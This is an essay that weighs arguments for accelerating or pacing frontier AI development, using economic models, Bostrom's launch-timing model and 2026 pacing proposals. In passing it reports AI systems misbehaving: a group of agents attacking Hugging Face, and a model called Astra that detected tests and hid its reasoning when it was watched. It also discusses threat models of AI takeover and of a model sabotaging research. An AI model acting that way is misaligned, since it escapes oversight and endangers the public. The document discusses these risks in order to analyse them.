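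Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but they say the failure would have to be severe and lasting. That seems reasonable for technology in general, where growing wealth has decades to change people's priorities. It is less reassuring for AI, because the most dangerous period in the AI Futures Project's example lasts 18 months, and a short failure could be enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't oppose regulation. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely by leading to strict regulation sooner.

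*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner deciding how much extinction risk to accept in return for the rapid growth that AI might bring. When extra consumption loses its value quickly (γ above 1), the planner accepts very little risk, however fast the growth. So the same preference that leads a rich society to pay for safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also makes it unwilling to risk extinction for faster growth. Supporters of speed therefore have to show that it lowers the risk, because they can't rely on the extra wealth to make up for a higher one.

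### Defenders with a head start

Another argument for speed is that it would widen defenders' technological lead over attackers. Governments and large drug companies have far more money and skilled staff than terrorist groups, and they usually have the best tools years earlier. If science moves faster, a head start of the same number of years covers more progress.

In a simple case, faster growth widens the defenders' lead over small groups. Suppose defenders use the best tools, whose power grows at a rate g a year, and small groups can use only tools that are L years old. The defenders' tools are then e^(gL) times as powerful. With growth of 5 percent a year and a delay of ten years, the ratio is about 1.6. If growth doubles to 10 percent, the ratio rises to about 2.7.

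AI could shorten the delay as well as raise the growth rate. If anyone can ask a model to explain the latest methods, small groups may be only three years behind. At 10 percent growth, the ratio would then be about 1.3, lower than when science moved half as fast. In general, doubling the speed of progress widens the lead only if the delay shrinks by less than half. Companies and governments therefore affect the lead by deciding who can use the newest models, as well as by changing the pace of research.

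In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy examines the danger from engineered viruses. He cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, which argues that the main obstacle to making biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research, not access to materials. AI might remove that kind of obstacle. A 2023 paper by Soice and colleagues showed language models acting as tutors for would-be weapon makers, though critics pointed out that it made no comparison with an ordinary search engine. Some laboratory skills also never appear in the texts that models learn from. The delay caused by the difficulty of the research will probably shrink, but it is hard to say by how much.

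A wide lead may not be enough protection, because a group that can make one very deadly virus is dangerous even if its tools are far behind everyone else's. Safety then depends on whether defenders have vaccines and detection systems ready in time. Suppose these take five years to build after a new threat becomes possible. If such a group needs ten years to acquire the threat, defenders have five years to spare, but if it needs only three, the world is exposed for two. Faster science helps if it also speeds up the building of defenses, but factories and public health systems don't grow as quickly as knowledge.

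Supporters of faster AI can reasonably reply that the danger depends on which field moves faster. Clancy describes a philanthropist who speeds up academic biology, so that bioweapons arrive before AI has produced the defenses that would have stopped them. Faster AI would have helped in that scenario, but only if AI is more useful for defense than for attack, and the same model might be good at both. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate and that secrecy lasts "perhaps half a decade". Clancy notes that even several years could be valuable if AI is about to change the world.

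Forecasts give some support to the idea that the danger will pass. Clancy uses a tournament in which 170 people, half subject experts and half generalists with good forecasting records (superforecasters), estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity. The experts' median was 1.22 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 10.25 percent by 2100. This implies a risk of about 0.35 percent a year between 2030 and 2050, and only about 0.05 percent a year after that. If the experts are right, there is a dangerous period that faster progress could shorten.

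But the superforecasters' figures imply a much smaller fall, from about 0.06 to 0.05 percent a year. The experts also expected a similar drop in the annual risk from pathogens that nobody had engineered, from about 0.2 to 0.07 percent. Perhaps they thought better medicine would protect people from both, or perhaps they didn't raise their estimates enough when the question covered fifty more years. Neither group was forecasting what would happen if science sped up, so their figures don't show that faster progress would make the risk fall sooner.

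### What delay costs people alive now

The most direct argument for speed is that faster progress could bring better medicine and higher incomes sooner, and people who die in the meantime will never benefit from them.

Clancy estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If there is no chance that science ends civilization, the dangers it creates would have to kill more than about 0.15 percent of the population each year to outweigh its benefits. That is about 12 million people a year in a world of eight billion, substantially more than the tournament's forecasts.

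Including the risk of extinction changes the answer. The experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the experts' figures, speeding up science is worthwhile in one version of Clancy's model only if the whole future is worth no more than 100 years of life as it is now. A person using the superforecasters' figures would have to value the distant future extremely highly to oppose speeding up science. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters, but his calculation covers only biological dangers, so the hazards of AI itself would be additional.

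Some supporters of faster AI don't think the distant future should decide the question. They are responding to Bostrom's older argument that a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is worth more than saving billions of lives, because so many people could live in the future. They first reply that nobody can predict effects so far ahead. Experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years, and voters would reject a war whose only justification was its benefits in a billion years.

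They also say that AI differs from an asteroid, which could leave a planet where no civilization ever arises again. AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and might build a civilization of their own. That would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but it wouldn't leave the universe empty. On this view, the lives that AI might take should be weighed against the lives it might save, and AI powerful enough to kill everyone should also be powerful enough to save lives.

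We can therefore estimate, at least roughly, how many lives a delay would lose. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would lose 62 million lives. With eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of human extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Some supporters of acceleration agree that a one-year delay would be well worth it if it lowered the chance by ten points. A ten-year delay that lowered it by only one point would lose 620 million lives to save an average of 80 million.

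The threshold is lower if AI does less for medicine. If it prevented only one death in ten, a year's delay would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.08 percentage points. So people who expect the most from AI have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they also think extra time does little for safety. Many of them do, partly because they believe technologies become safer mainly through use. But this calculation can't show whether delay is worthwhile without an estimate of how much extra time improves safety.

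One objection to the case for speed is that it ignores everyone who might live later. Another is that an AI civilization might have no conscious experiences, so nobody would enjoy the future it built. Supporters of speed see no reason why only biological brains should be conscious. They add that delay helps the distant future only if it changes the eventual outcome, not just its timing. That is correct, but some delays could change the outcome. If extra time allowed people to build AI systems they can correct instead of systems that kill them, the effect would be permanent.

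Another objection is that society could speed up medical AI, such as the protein-modeling program AlphaFold, and delay general-purpose systems. Supporters of speed answer that medicine depends on the rest of the economy. Spending more on medical research in 1925 wouldn't have given hospitals MRI scanners, because building them also required other industries, including large plants for liquefying helium. They conclude that general-purpose AI would help the sick more than a specialized tool.

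But that answer also implies that delay does less harm. If new treatments have to wait for factories and clinical trials, holding back the best AI models for a year might delay those treatments by only a few months, and researchers could keep using existing models. The harm also depends on when the delay happens. Even Bostrom's 2026 paper allows for a short pause once AI is very advanced.

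## The case for speed early and caution late

Some people who fear advanced AI have still wanted it to come sooner. They think speed does little harm at first and may help, because it can leave more time for care once the systems become dangerous. They disagree about when the early period ends. Some think it ended around 2020, while Bostrom would keep moving quickly until someone is able to build AGI.

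### Using up spare computing power

The oldest version of this view is about overhang. How much AI the world can run depends on how many chips it has and how well people can use them. Chips keep getting better and more plentiful even when nobody uses them for AI. If researchers discover how to build very capable AI while chips are scarce, companies can run only a few copies and must wait for new factories to run many more, whereas if the discovery comes years later, the chips for a great many copies already exist. An early discovery would therefore give people time to get used to powerful AI while there is still little of it.

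Suppose one copy of such a system needs every suitable chip in the world, and the supply of chips doubles each year. If researchers find the method today, the world can run one copy now, two in a year and 32 in five years. If they find it in five years, the number jumps from zero to 32 at once. The earlier discovery gives people five years of practice, but it also exposes them to five years of state hazard.

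Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, made this argument in 2023. He thought the safest course was for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. He expected this to make coordination easier for companies and governments and to give them more time to learn from real systems how to make AI safe.

The argument assumes that people can't get much more AI without more chips. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an If Anyone Builds It piece that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, disputes this. A system that uses much of the world's computing power might be smart enough to invent better methods and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand faster systems. There seems to be plenty of room for such improvements, since a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human body uses about as much as a large light bulb.

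Training a system may also take far more hardware than running it. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and needs ten chips to run each copy. When training ends, it can immediately run 10,000 copies on those chips, no matter how early it started.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware, and they take this as a sign that the argument was an excuse. Altman's motives don't settle whether the argument was correct. But an early start was supposed to keep change gradual because new chips would arrive slowly, and a company that speeds up the supply of chips weakens that limit. The overhang argument now seems stronger as a case against pausing research while chips accumulate than as a case for hurrying.

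### What a year is worth

A more careful version of the argument, also from 2023, compares the value of time now with the value of time later. Suppose a discovery makes AI a year more advanced today. Other developers would have made some of this progress anyway, and slower work such as building chip factories and training engineers doesn't speed up by as much. The most dangerous systems might therefore arrive only half a year early. People lose a year now and regain half a year later, so they break even if a year just before those systems arrive is worth twice as much as a year now.

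More generally, if people regain a fraction *a* of each year they lose, and a later year is worth *v* times as much as a present one, the discovery does no net harm as long as *a* × *v* is at least 1. If they regain nothing, it does net harm however large *v* is.

Time could be more useful later because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and governments would take the risk more seriously. The person who proposed these numbers guessed that faster progress went from helpful to harmful around 2020, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. If someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, developers might have used up the easy improvements by 2018, and safety researchers would have had longer to work with capable models. The same person thought that by 2023 faster progress probably did more harm than good, though less than many people feared.

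The date was only a guess. Safety research in 2023 may have achieved so little, compared with later work on more dangerous systems, that speed was still worthwhile then. But if the original estimate is right, the argument does not support speeding up AI in general today.

It does support some activities that speed up AI as a side effect. One is publishing what language-model agents can do. These programs, such as today's coding agents, call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task in steps. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, a small later investment could have caused a sudden jump in what AI could do. Publishing test results would lead companies to make some of that investment sooner. One estimate was that each day of acceleration would slow later progress by half a day, though anything from nothing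 to 0.9 of a day seemed possible.

Agents also looked safer than larger models. They work in steps that people can read, and a well-designed agent can do the same job with a weaker model, which is less likely to hide aims of its own. But the readable steps only help if someone reads them, and many users of coding agents seem to approve actions by reflex.

Test results are probably more useful to outsiders than to developers, who already have a good sense of what their models can do. Companies that underestimate their models may take too few precautions, and governments are more likely to act when they have clear evidence of dangerous abilities. One rough guess from 2023 was that the benefits of sharing this information were five to ten times as large as the harm from accelerating AI. That was an argument for publishing tests. It did not extend to having safety researchers deliberately improve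 agents, partly because companies were already doing so.

The trade of a year for half a year can't apply to all progress at once. If everything moves a year ahead, including chip factories and trained engineers, dangerous systems arrive a full year early and nobody regains any time. People regain time only when the faster parts of the work get ahead of the slow parts, which then hold up further progress. More investment in chip production would probably have the opposite effect, since it speeds up one of the slow parts.

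### Does early progress compound?

Critics of this reasoning say that progress builds on itself, so even a small advance today makes every later system arrive sooner, including the first one that could kill everyone. They also doubt that developers can remove an overhang safely, because finding out what an existing model can do is a way of discovering new capabilities, and nobody knows in advance which ones are dangerous.

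An early advance makes later capability levels arrive sooner, but compounding doesn't make the shift larger. Suppose capability C grows exponentially as C = C₀e^(kt), where k is the growth rate and t is time in years. A discovery that multiplies capability by m brings every later level forward by ln(m)/k years. If capability doubles each year, a discovery that doubles it brings the dangerous level forward by one year, whether that level was two years away or twenty. The shift stays at one year even as the difference in capability widens. The shift is also constant whenever the growth rate depends only on the current level, because the discovery moves capability ahead on the same curve.

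The effect on later dates changes only if the discovery also alters the speed of later work. It may use up improvements that others would have found easily, which slows later progress, or attract money and researchers, which speeds it up. Some preliminary, unpublished work on past technologies found no sign that a large advance changed the percentage growth rate afterwards. If AI behaves the same way, a year lost now will not be recovered later.

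People also disagree about how much secrecy can slow progress. The usual example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Critics of acceleration say that only a small circle knew about the method at first, and that this delayed progress considerably. Others reply that several people found it independently within months of GPT-3's release, and that it became popular only once models were good enough to benefit from it. If so, keeping it secret for longer would have achieved little.

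The critics also want stronger evidence before anyone accepts an argument for speed, because companies and researchers can gain money and prestige from moving faster. That is a good reason to check these arguments for bias. But the benefits of sharing information still matter, since a government that doesn't know what AI can do is also dangerous.

### When to have the operation

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks how long people alive today should wait before launching superintelligent AI. In his model, they live another 40 years on average without it. If the launch succeeds, better medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so they live about 1,400 more years on average. If it fails, everyone dies.

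If a person has 40 years left to live without AI and would have 1,400 after a successful launch, launching immediately gives them a longer life on average than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance of failure. This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If AI extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be one third.

The option to wait makes the decision less extreme. In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety research lowers the chance of failure by a fixed percentage each year, while about 2.5 percent of people die each year from other causes. The table lists some of Bostrom's best waiting times, and the last column, calculated from his formula, shows how far the risk should fall before launch.

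| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | Launch when risk reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

In the model, if safety research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, a starting risk of 20 percent justifies a wait of eight months, and a starting risk of 50 percent justifies a wait of more than nine years. Slower safety research can shorten the justified wait. If research lowers the risk by only 1 percent a year, launching immediately is the best choice at a starting risk of 50 percent, because the deaths that occur during a wait would outweigh the gain in safety.

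The thresholds in the last column come from the point at which another year of waiting costs as much expected life as it saves. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the rate at which the risk falls. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

For a fall of 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105, so p is about 0.0243 / 0.130, or 19 percent. Under the model, people should therefore accept almost a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

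Some of the results depend heavily on how people value the future. If they give each year 3 percent less weight than the one before, the recommended wait at a 50 percent risk rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years when safety research is moderately fast. When safety research lowers the risk by only 1 percent a year, the recommendation changes from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the recommendation changes back to an immediate launch.

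### Moving quickly, then pausing

So far, safety research in the model always progresses at the same speed. Bostrom thinks it will speed up sharply once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow again after a few months or a year, once they have solved the easier problems. With these changes in speed, the best plan in most of the cases he tries includes a pause of a few months to a few years after AGI is built. It is often also worth reaching AGI faster.

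Suppose the risk is 40 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year until AGI exists. A company can reach AGI in five years, or in three if it hurries. Six months of studying the finished system halves the remaining risk.

| Plan | Launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry, no pause | 3 years | 29% |
| Hurry, then pause | 3.5 years | 15% |
| Don't hurry, no pause | 5 years | 24% |
| Don't hurry, then pause | 5.5 years | 12% |

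A company that hurries and then pauses launches sooner and more safely than one that does neither, but its launch is safer only because of the pause. If the slower company also pauses, its launch is about three percentage points safer than the faster company's. Bostrom's approach still favors the faster company, because about 5 percent of people would die from other causes during the two extra years the slower company takes. If a rival forces the faster company to skip its pause, its launch is the most dangerous in the table.

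The plan therefore depends on whether companies will stop when they reach AGI. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, partly because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that the current leader is only a few months ahead. A pause of a year or more would probably need an agreement between rivals or government action.

Better testing could shorten the pause or show that it should continue. In one version of the model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20 percent risk passes a test four times out of five, so one pass is weak evidence of safety. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when the results are bad.

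During a pause, AI systems slightly weaker than AGI could also raise the chance of a major war or help someone make biological weapons, so Bostrom wants the pause to be fairly short. He expects new medicines to lower death rates more slowly than these dangers could appear, because clinical trials take time.

He thinks badly planned pauses could do more harm than good. If a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may be less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Research could move to less careful countries or, if the rules exempt national security, into military projects. A temporary ban could become permanent, and enforcing it could require a dangerous amount of government power.

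Some of these problems are less serious for a short, late pause. If the supply of chips doubles every year, it grows by about 40 percent during a six-month pause and 32-fold during a five-year one. But a late pause can still move research into secret projects, and companies and governments would face more pressure to cheat because AGI would already be within reach. Relying on them to arrange their first such pause at that point would be risky.

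### Whose future counts

The preference for speed depends largely on counting only the interests of people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that many people care about future generations and would never accept such risks for a longer life. He also accuses Bostrom of giving himself an easy answer to critics, which is that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

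Bostrom states the limit plainly and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he also sums up its practical implication as advice to move quickly toward AGI, and readers could easily remember the advice without the limit.

Even a modest concern for the future can justify a much longer wait. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that existing people live longest on average, about 910 years, by launching after 9.4 years. Suppose they would give up a tenth of that to make humanity's survival more likely. They could then wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19 percent. But about 39 percent of people alive today would die before the launch, compared with 21 percent under the 9.4-year wait.

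Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait even longer. The same formula applies if we replace a person's yearly chance of dying with the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity. If that chance is 0.1 percent, and a successful launch removes it, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the risk from AI is just under 1 percent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) had earlier found a large difference between the two perspectives as well. Its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and worried that people who valued only their own survival would accept a higher risk.

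Defenders of Bostrom's approach can reply that governments already put living people first and spend little on the distant future. But a government can put living people first and still care whether anyone lives after them. Governments also plan for nuclear waste and climate change over periods longer than most voters will live.

Another problem arises from a footnote in Bostrom's paper, where he allows the risk of failure to be read as the share of people who would die. Under the simplest model, it would then be acceptable to kill almost 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, but the original gamble is arguably worse, because if it fails nobody survives to rebuild. Bostrom's later models favor more caution because they give less weight to extra years in an already long life, but they still leave out future generations.

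Haggstrom also thinks that nobody should build superintelligent AI without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison supports him, because a surgeon normally asks for the patient's consent first. People's interests would also conflict. Bostrom notes that old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy people, who can wait for a safer one. Haggstrom criticizes Amodei in the same essay for pressing ahead without consent, though Amodei has since called for slower progress.

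The case for hurrying also weakens if people can live longer without superintelligent AI. Suppose ordinary medicine, perhaps with help from existing AI models, raised the average remaining life from 40 to 80 years. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula would then rise from nine years to about 15, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to 10 percent.

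## The case for slowing the most advanced systems

Bostrom would save most of the caution for after AGI exists. Supporters of pacing want companies to slow down sooner, because AI already helps build its successors and could soon advance faster than anyone can make it safe.

Safeguards take time to develop because researchers have to find out how a new model misbehaves, change its training or supervision, and check that the change worked. Suppose this takes eight months. If a company builds a new generation of model every year, each model has its own safeguards for only the last four of its twelve months as the newest. If the company builds one every four months, two newer models have appeared by the time a model's safeguards are ready, so the newest model never has its own. AI can speed up safety research too, but safeguards will still fall behind if it speeds up capability research more.

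Companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT or Claude as they do today, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. She thinks existing models could still transform science and medicine. The policy institute IFP proposes that governments act once automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, for example by encouraging companies to move computing power and staff from that research to new applications. Adoption could then grow faster while advances in capability are delayed.

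Slowing the most advanced systems might not reduce everyday harm, because current systems would be doing more tasks. Supporters mostly worry about catastrophes, and they think the risk of one depends more on how capable the best models are than on how many people use the current ones.

### What changed after 2023

Some people called for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says this made little sense then, because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later systems.

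By the summer of 2026, many people at the frontier companies wanted at least the option of slowing down. In July, 1,386 employees, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, said that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse. The employees who signed know how fast their companies are moving, but we can't infer from their signatures which limits they would accept.

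Amodei went further in September and said that companies must slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models. The other was the July attack by a group of OpenAI agents on the software platform Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

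Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for alignment research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses he sees for the time, including interpretability, more testing and running companies better. Amodei is well placed to judge how much researchers can learn from current models, but he has no measurement of how much safer a year of that work would make future models.

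Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

### Slowing down or stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls a pause in development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because AI could do so much good. He thinks companies can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

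Others think slowing down is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour doesn't make this safe, so the driver should stop. But slowing down helps if the driver can see the edge in time to brake. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether there will be clear warnings before an AI catastrophe. Amodei treats the Hugging Face attack as one such warning, while Häggström doubts that anyone knows how close a catastrophe is.

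In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have companies resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. He thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, and that no country can gain that much time by slowing down alone.

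The writer Scott Alexander also supports a global pause, but he opposes telling careful companies and their employees to stop whether or not others do, a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). He worries that if no global pause follows, the most careful people will have left AI development to everyone else. Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that people who quit while raising the alarm do get attention.

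Whether a careful company should leave the AI race depends partly on how much its presence reduces the danger, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a global pause would cut the chance of catastrophe to 5 percent, and has a 10 percent chance of happening if the company stays. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if the company stays and 40 percent if it leaves. The company should then leave only if doing so raises the chance of a pause above about 61 percent. But if its presence lowers the danger only from 40 to 38 percent, it should leave if that raises the chance of a pause above about 15 percent. A company that wants to justify staying therefore has to show that its care greatly reduces the danger.

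### Four ways to pace the frontier

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, which lets opponents attack things that supporters don't want. The most detailed early attempt to define it is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options for the American government. All four would probably need auditors with extensive access to the companies.

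The simplest way to slow the most advanced systems is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. Capability would almost stop improving, although engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models, and companies might stockpile training data beforehand. Adoption would probably speed up, since customers would get the computing power. But a strict pause would also stop safety research that needs a lot of computing power, wasting some of the time gained. The group suggests a pause mainly as a stopgap until the government has better rules ready.

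Another option is to divide up each company's computing power. At least 70 percent would have to serve customers and at least 25 percent would go to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Companies would have to publish the safety research, because a regulator would find it hard to tell safety work from capability work. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then pay the full cost and give its rivals the results. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The safety share would start at about 5 percent and rise once the rules worked.

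*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposed a version that limits capability research directly. Companies would publish how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. The table shows the paper's example of a company before and after reallocating its computing power, with numbers rounded.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
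|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Automated checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers in this example get about 2.7 times as much computing power, so adoption could grow quickly. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the period of very rapid AI-driven progress by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a longer-lasting agreement.

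A percentage limit also gets looser as companies acquire more chips. If a company's computing power quadruples in a year, as in Gan's scenario, 19 percent of the new total is more computing power than 64 percent of the old one. Capability research would still be slower than without the limit, but it would have more computing power than it has today. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests a fixed limit instead, such as a tenth of what companies spend on computing power at the end of 2026.

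The AI Futures Project's third option limits which models can help with AI research. With a lag of nine months, a model that finished training in January could serve customers immediately but couldn't work on its successors until October. The lag doesn't restrict adoption and may even encourage companies to release models sooner. Capability would advance faster at first than under the limits on computing power, and more slowly later, when newer models would have contributed most to research. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much have less reason to object, because if they're right, the lag will have little effect. The lag also delays when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims.

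The last option is a cap on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would require each company to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent a month. That limit is very lenient compared with the standard in aviation, where American regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A cap would not fix the speed of capability growth or adoption, so a company could move quickly when it had good evidence of safety. It could also lower its assessed risk by choosing a safer but less efficient design.

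The AI Futures Project called this its best guess at the ideal system, if governments could run it well. By late November, Westover had argued on the group's blog against relying for now on a similar approach, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Such a rule might also apply too late, since someone could steal a dangerous model before the company deployed it. And if deploying models publicly can get a company into trouble, the company may keep them in-house, where outsiders learn less about them.

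These objections make the lag and a fixed limit on computing power look better as first steps. Both measures are cruder, because they slow safe work along with dangerous work, but an auditor can check a model's age or count chips without predicting a catastrophe.

The group was less certain about when to begin the slowdown. In the summer, all its members wanted strict limits in place by the time AI fully automates software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some thought starting immediately was clearly a good idea, while others expected little benefit. An early slowdown mostly adds time while systems are weaker, when that time is less useful, but it gives auditors practice and avoids relying on a future government to act at the last moment.

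### Whether rivals would catch up

If American companies slow down, Chinese ones could overtake them. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead is only four to eight months. But if the United States stopped, China would still need about a year to catch up, as mentioned earlier, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American methods and on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

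Together, these estimates imply that if American companies slowed to half speed instead of halting, Chinese companies should take longer than a year to close the gap. If China would need twelve months to close a six-month gap by itself, its companies would advance at about half the current American pace once they had no new American models to copy. During a slowdown, they could still copy some American work, so they would move a little faster than that and gradually catch up. This is a rough calculation from two uncertain estimates, and it fails if Chinese companies use AI to speed up their own research. A rule for American companies also would not recall models that anyone can already download.

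Racing might not preserve the American lead either. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so China could steal a very capable model soon after they build it. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing capability development while improving security might leave the United States further ahead at the most dangerous stage. This approach would also let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them.

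An international agreement could provide years, and perhaps decades, of extra time instead of about one year. But it could also create an overhang, which could make progress very fast if the agreement collapsed. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* also raises the difficulty of checking that both sides comply. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests banned only explosions that other countries could detect from a distance, and later treaties limited missiles that satellites could count. But from outside, a data center training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Governments would therefore need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside each other's data centers, which would take time to prepare.

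The same article criticizes Amodei for wanting both to slow down and to widen the lead over China, partly by restricting China's supply of chips. It cites a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In that model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and cutting off its chips doesn't make it more afraid. Chip controls might still make a pause last longer, even if they don't lead China to join it.

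### What companies have done alone

A company that pauses by itself gives its rivals time to win customers and investors. Rodriguez expects this disadvantage to grow as AI does more of the research, because a month's pause could then put a company several months behind. She also reports that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to say that it might relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

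Even so, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and paused work on its next model, Astra, after the Hugging Face attack, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Rodriguez says that after finding Astra was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI also delayed its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests.

The test results were hard to interpret. In about half the tests, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause may have improved security, but it ended before anyone could determine whether the model was safe.

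Anthropic announced two smaller steps in November. It delayed one pretraining run (the first stage of building a model) by six weeks while continuing its other research. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen. Lifland estimated how much each measure would delay dangerous AI if companies applied the waiting periods to every new model.

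| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The delays are short partly because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Even if each 14-day wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, six waits, one for each further generation Häggström imagines, would add up to only 84 days. Lifland still welcomes the experiment because it lets Anthropic practice a method that a government could later require for longer.

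### Agreements between competitors

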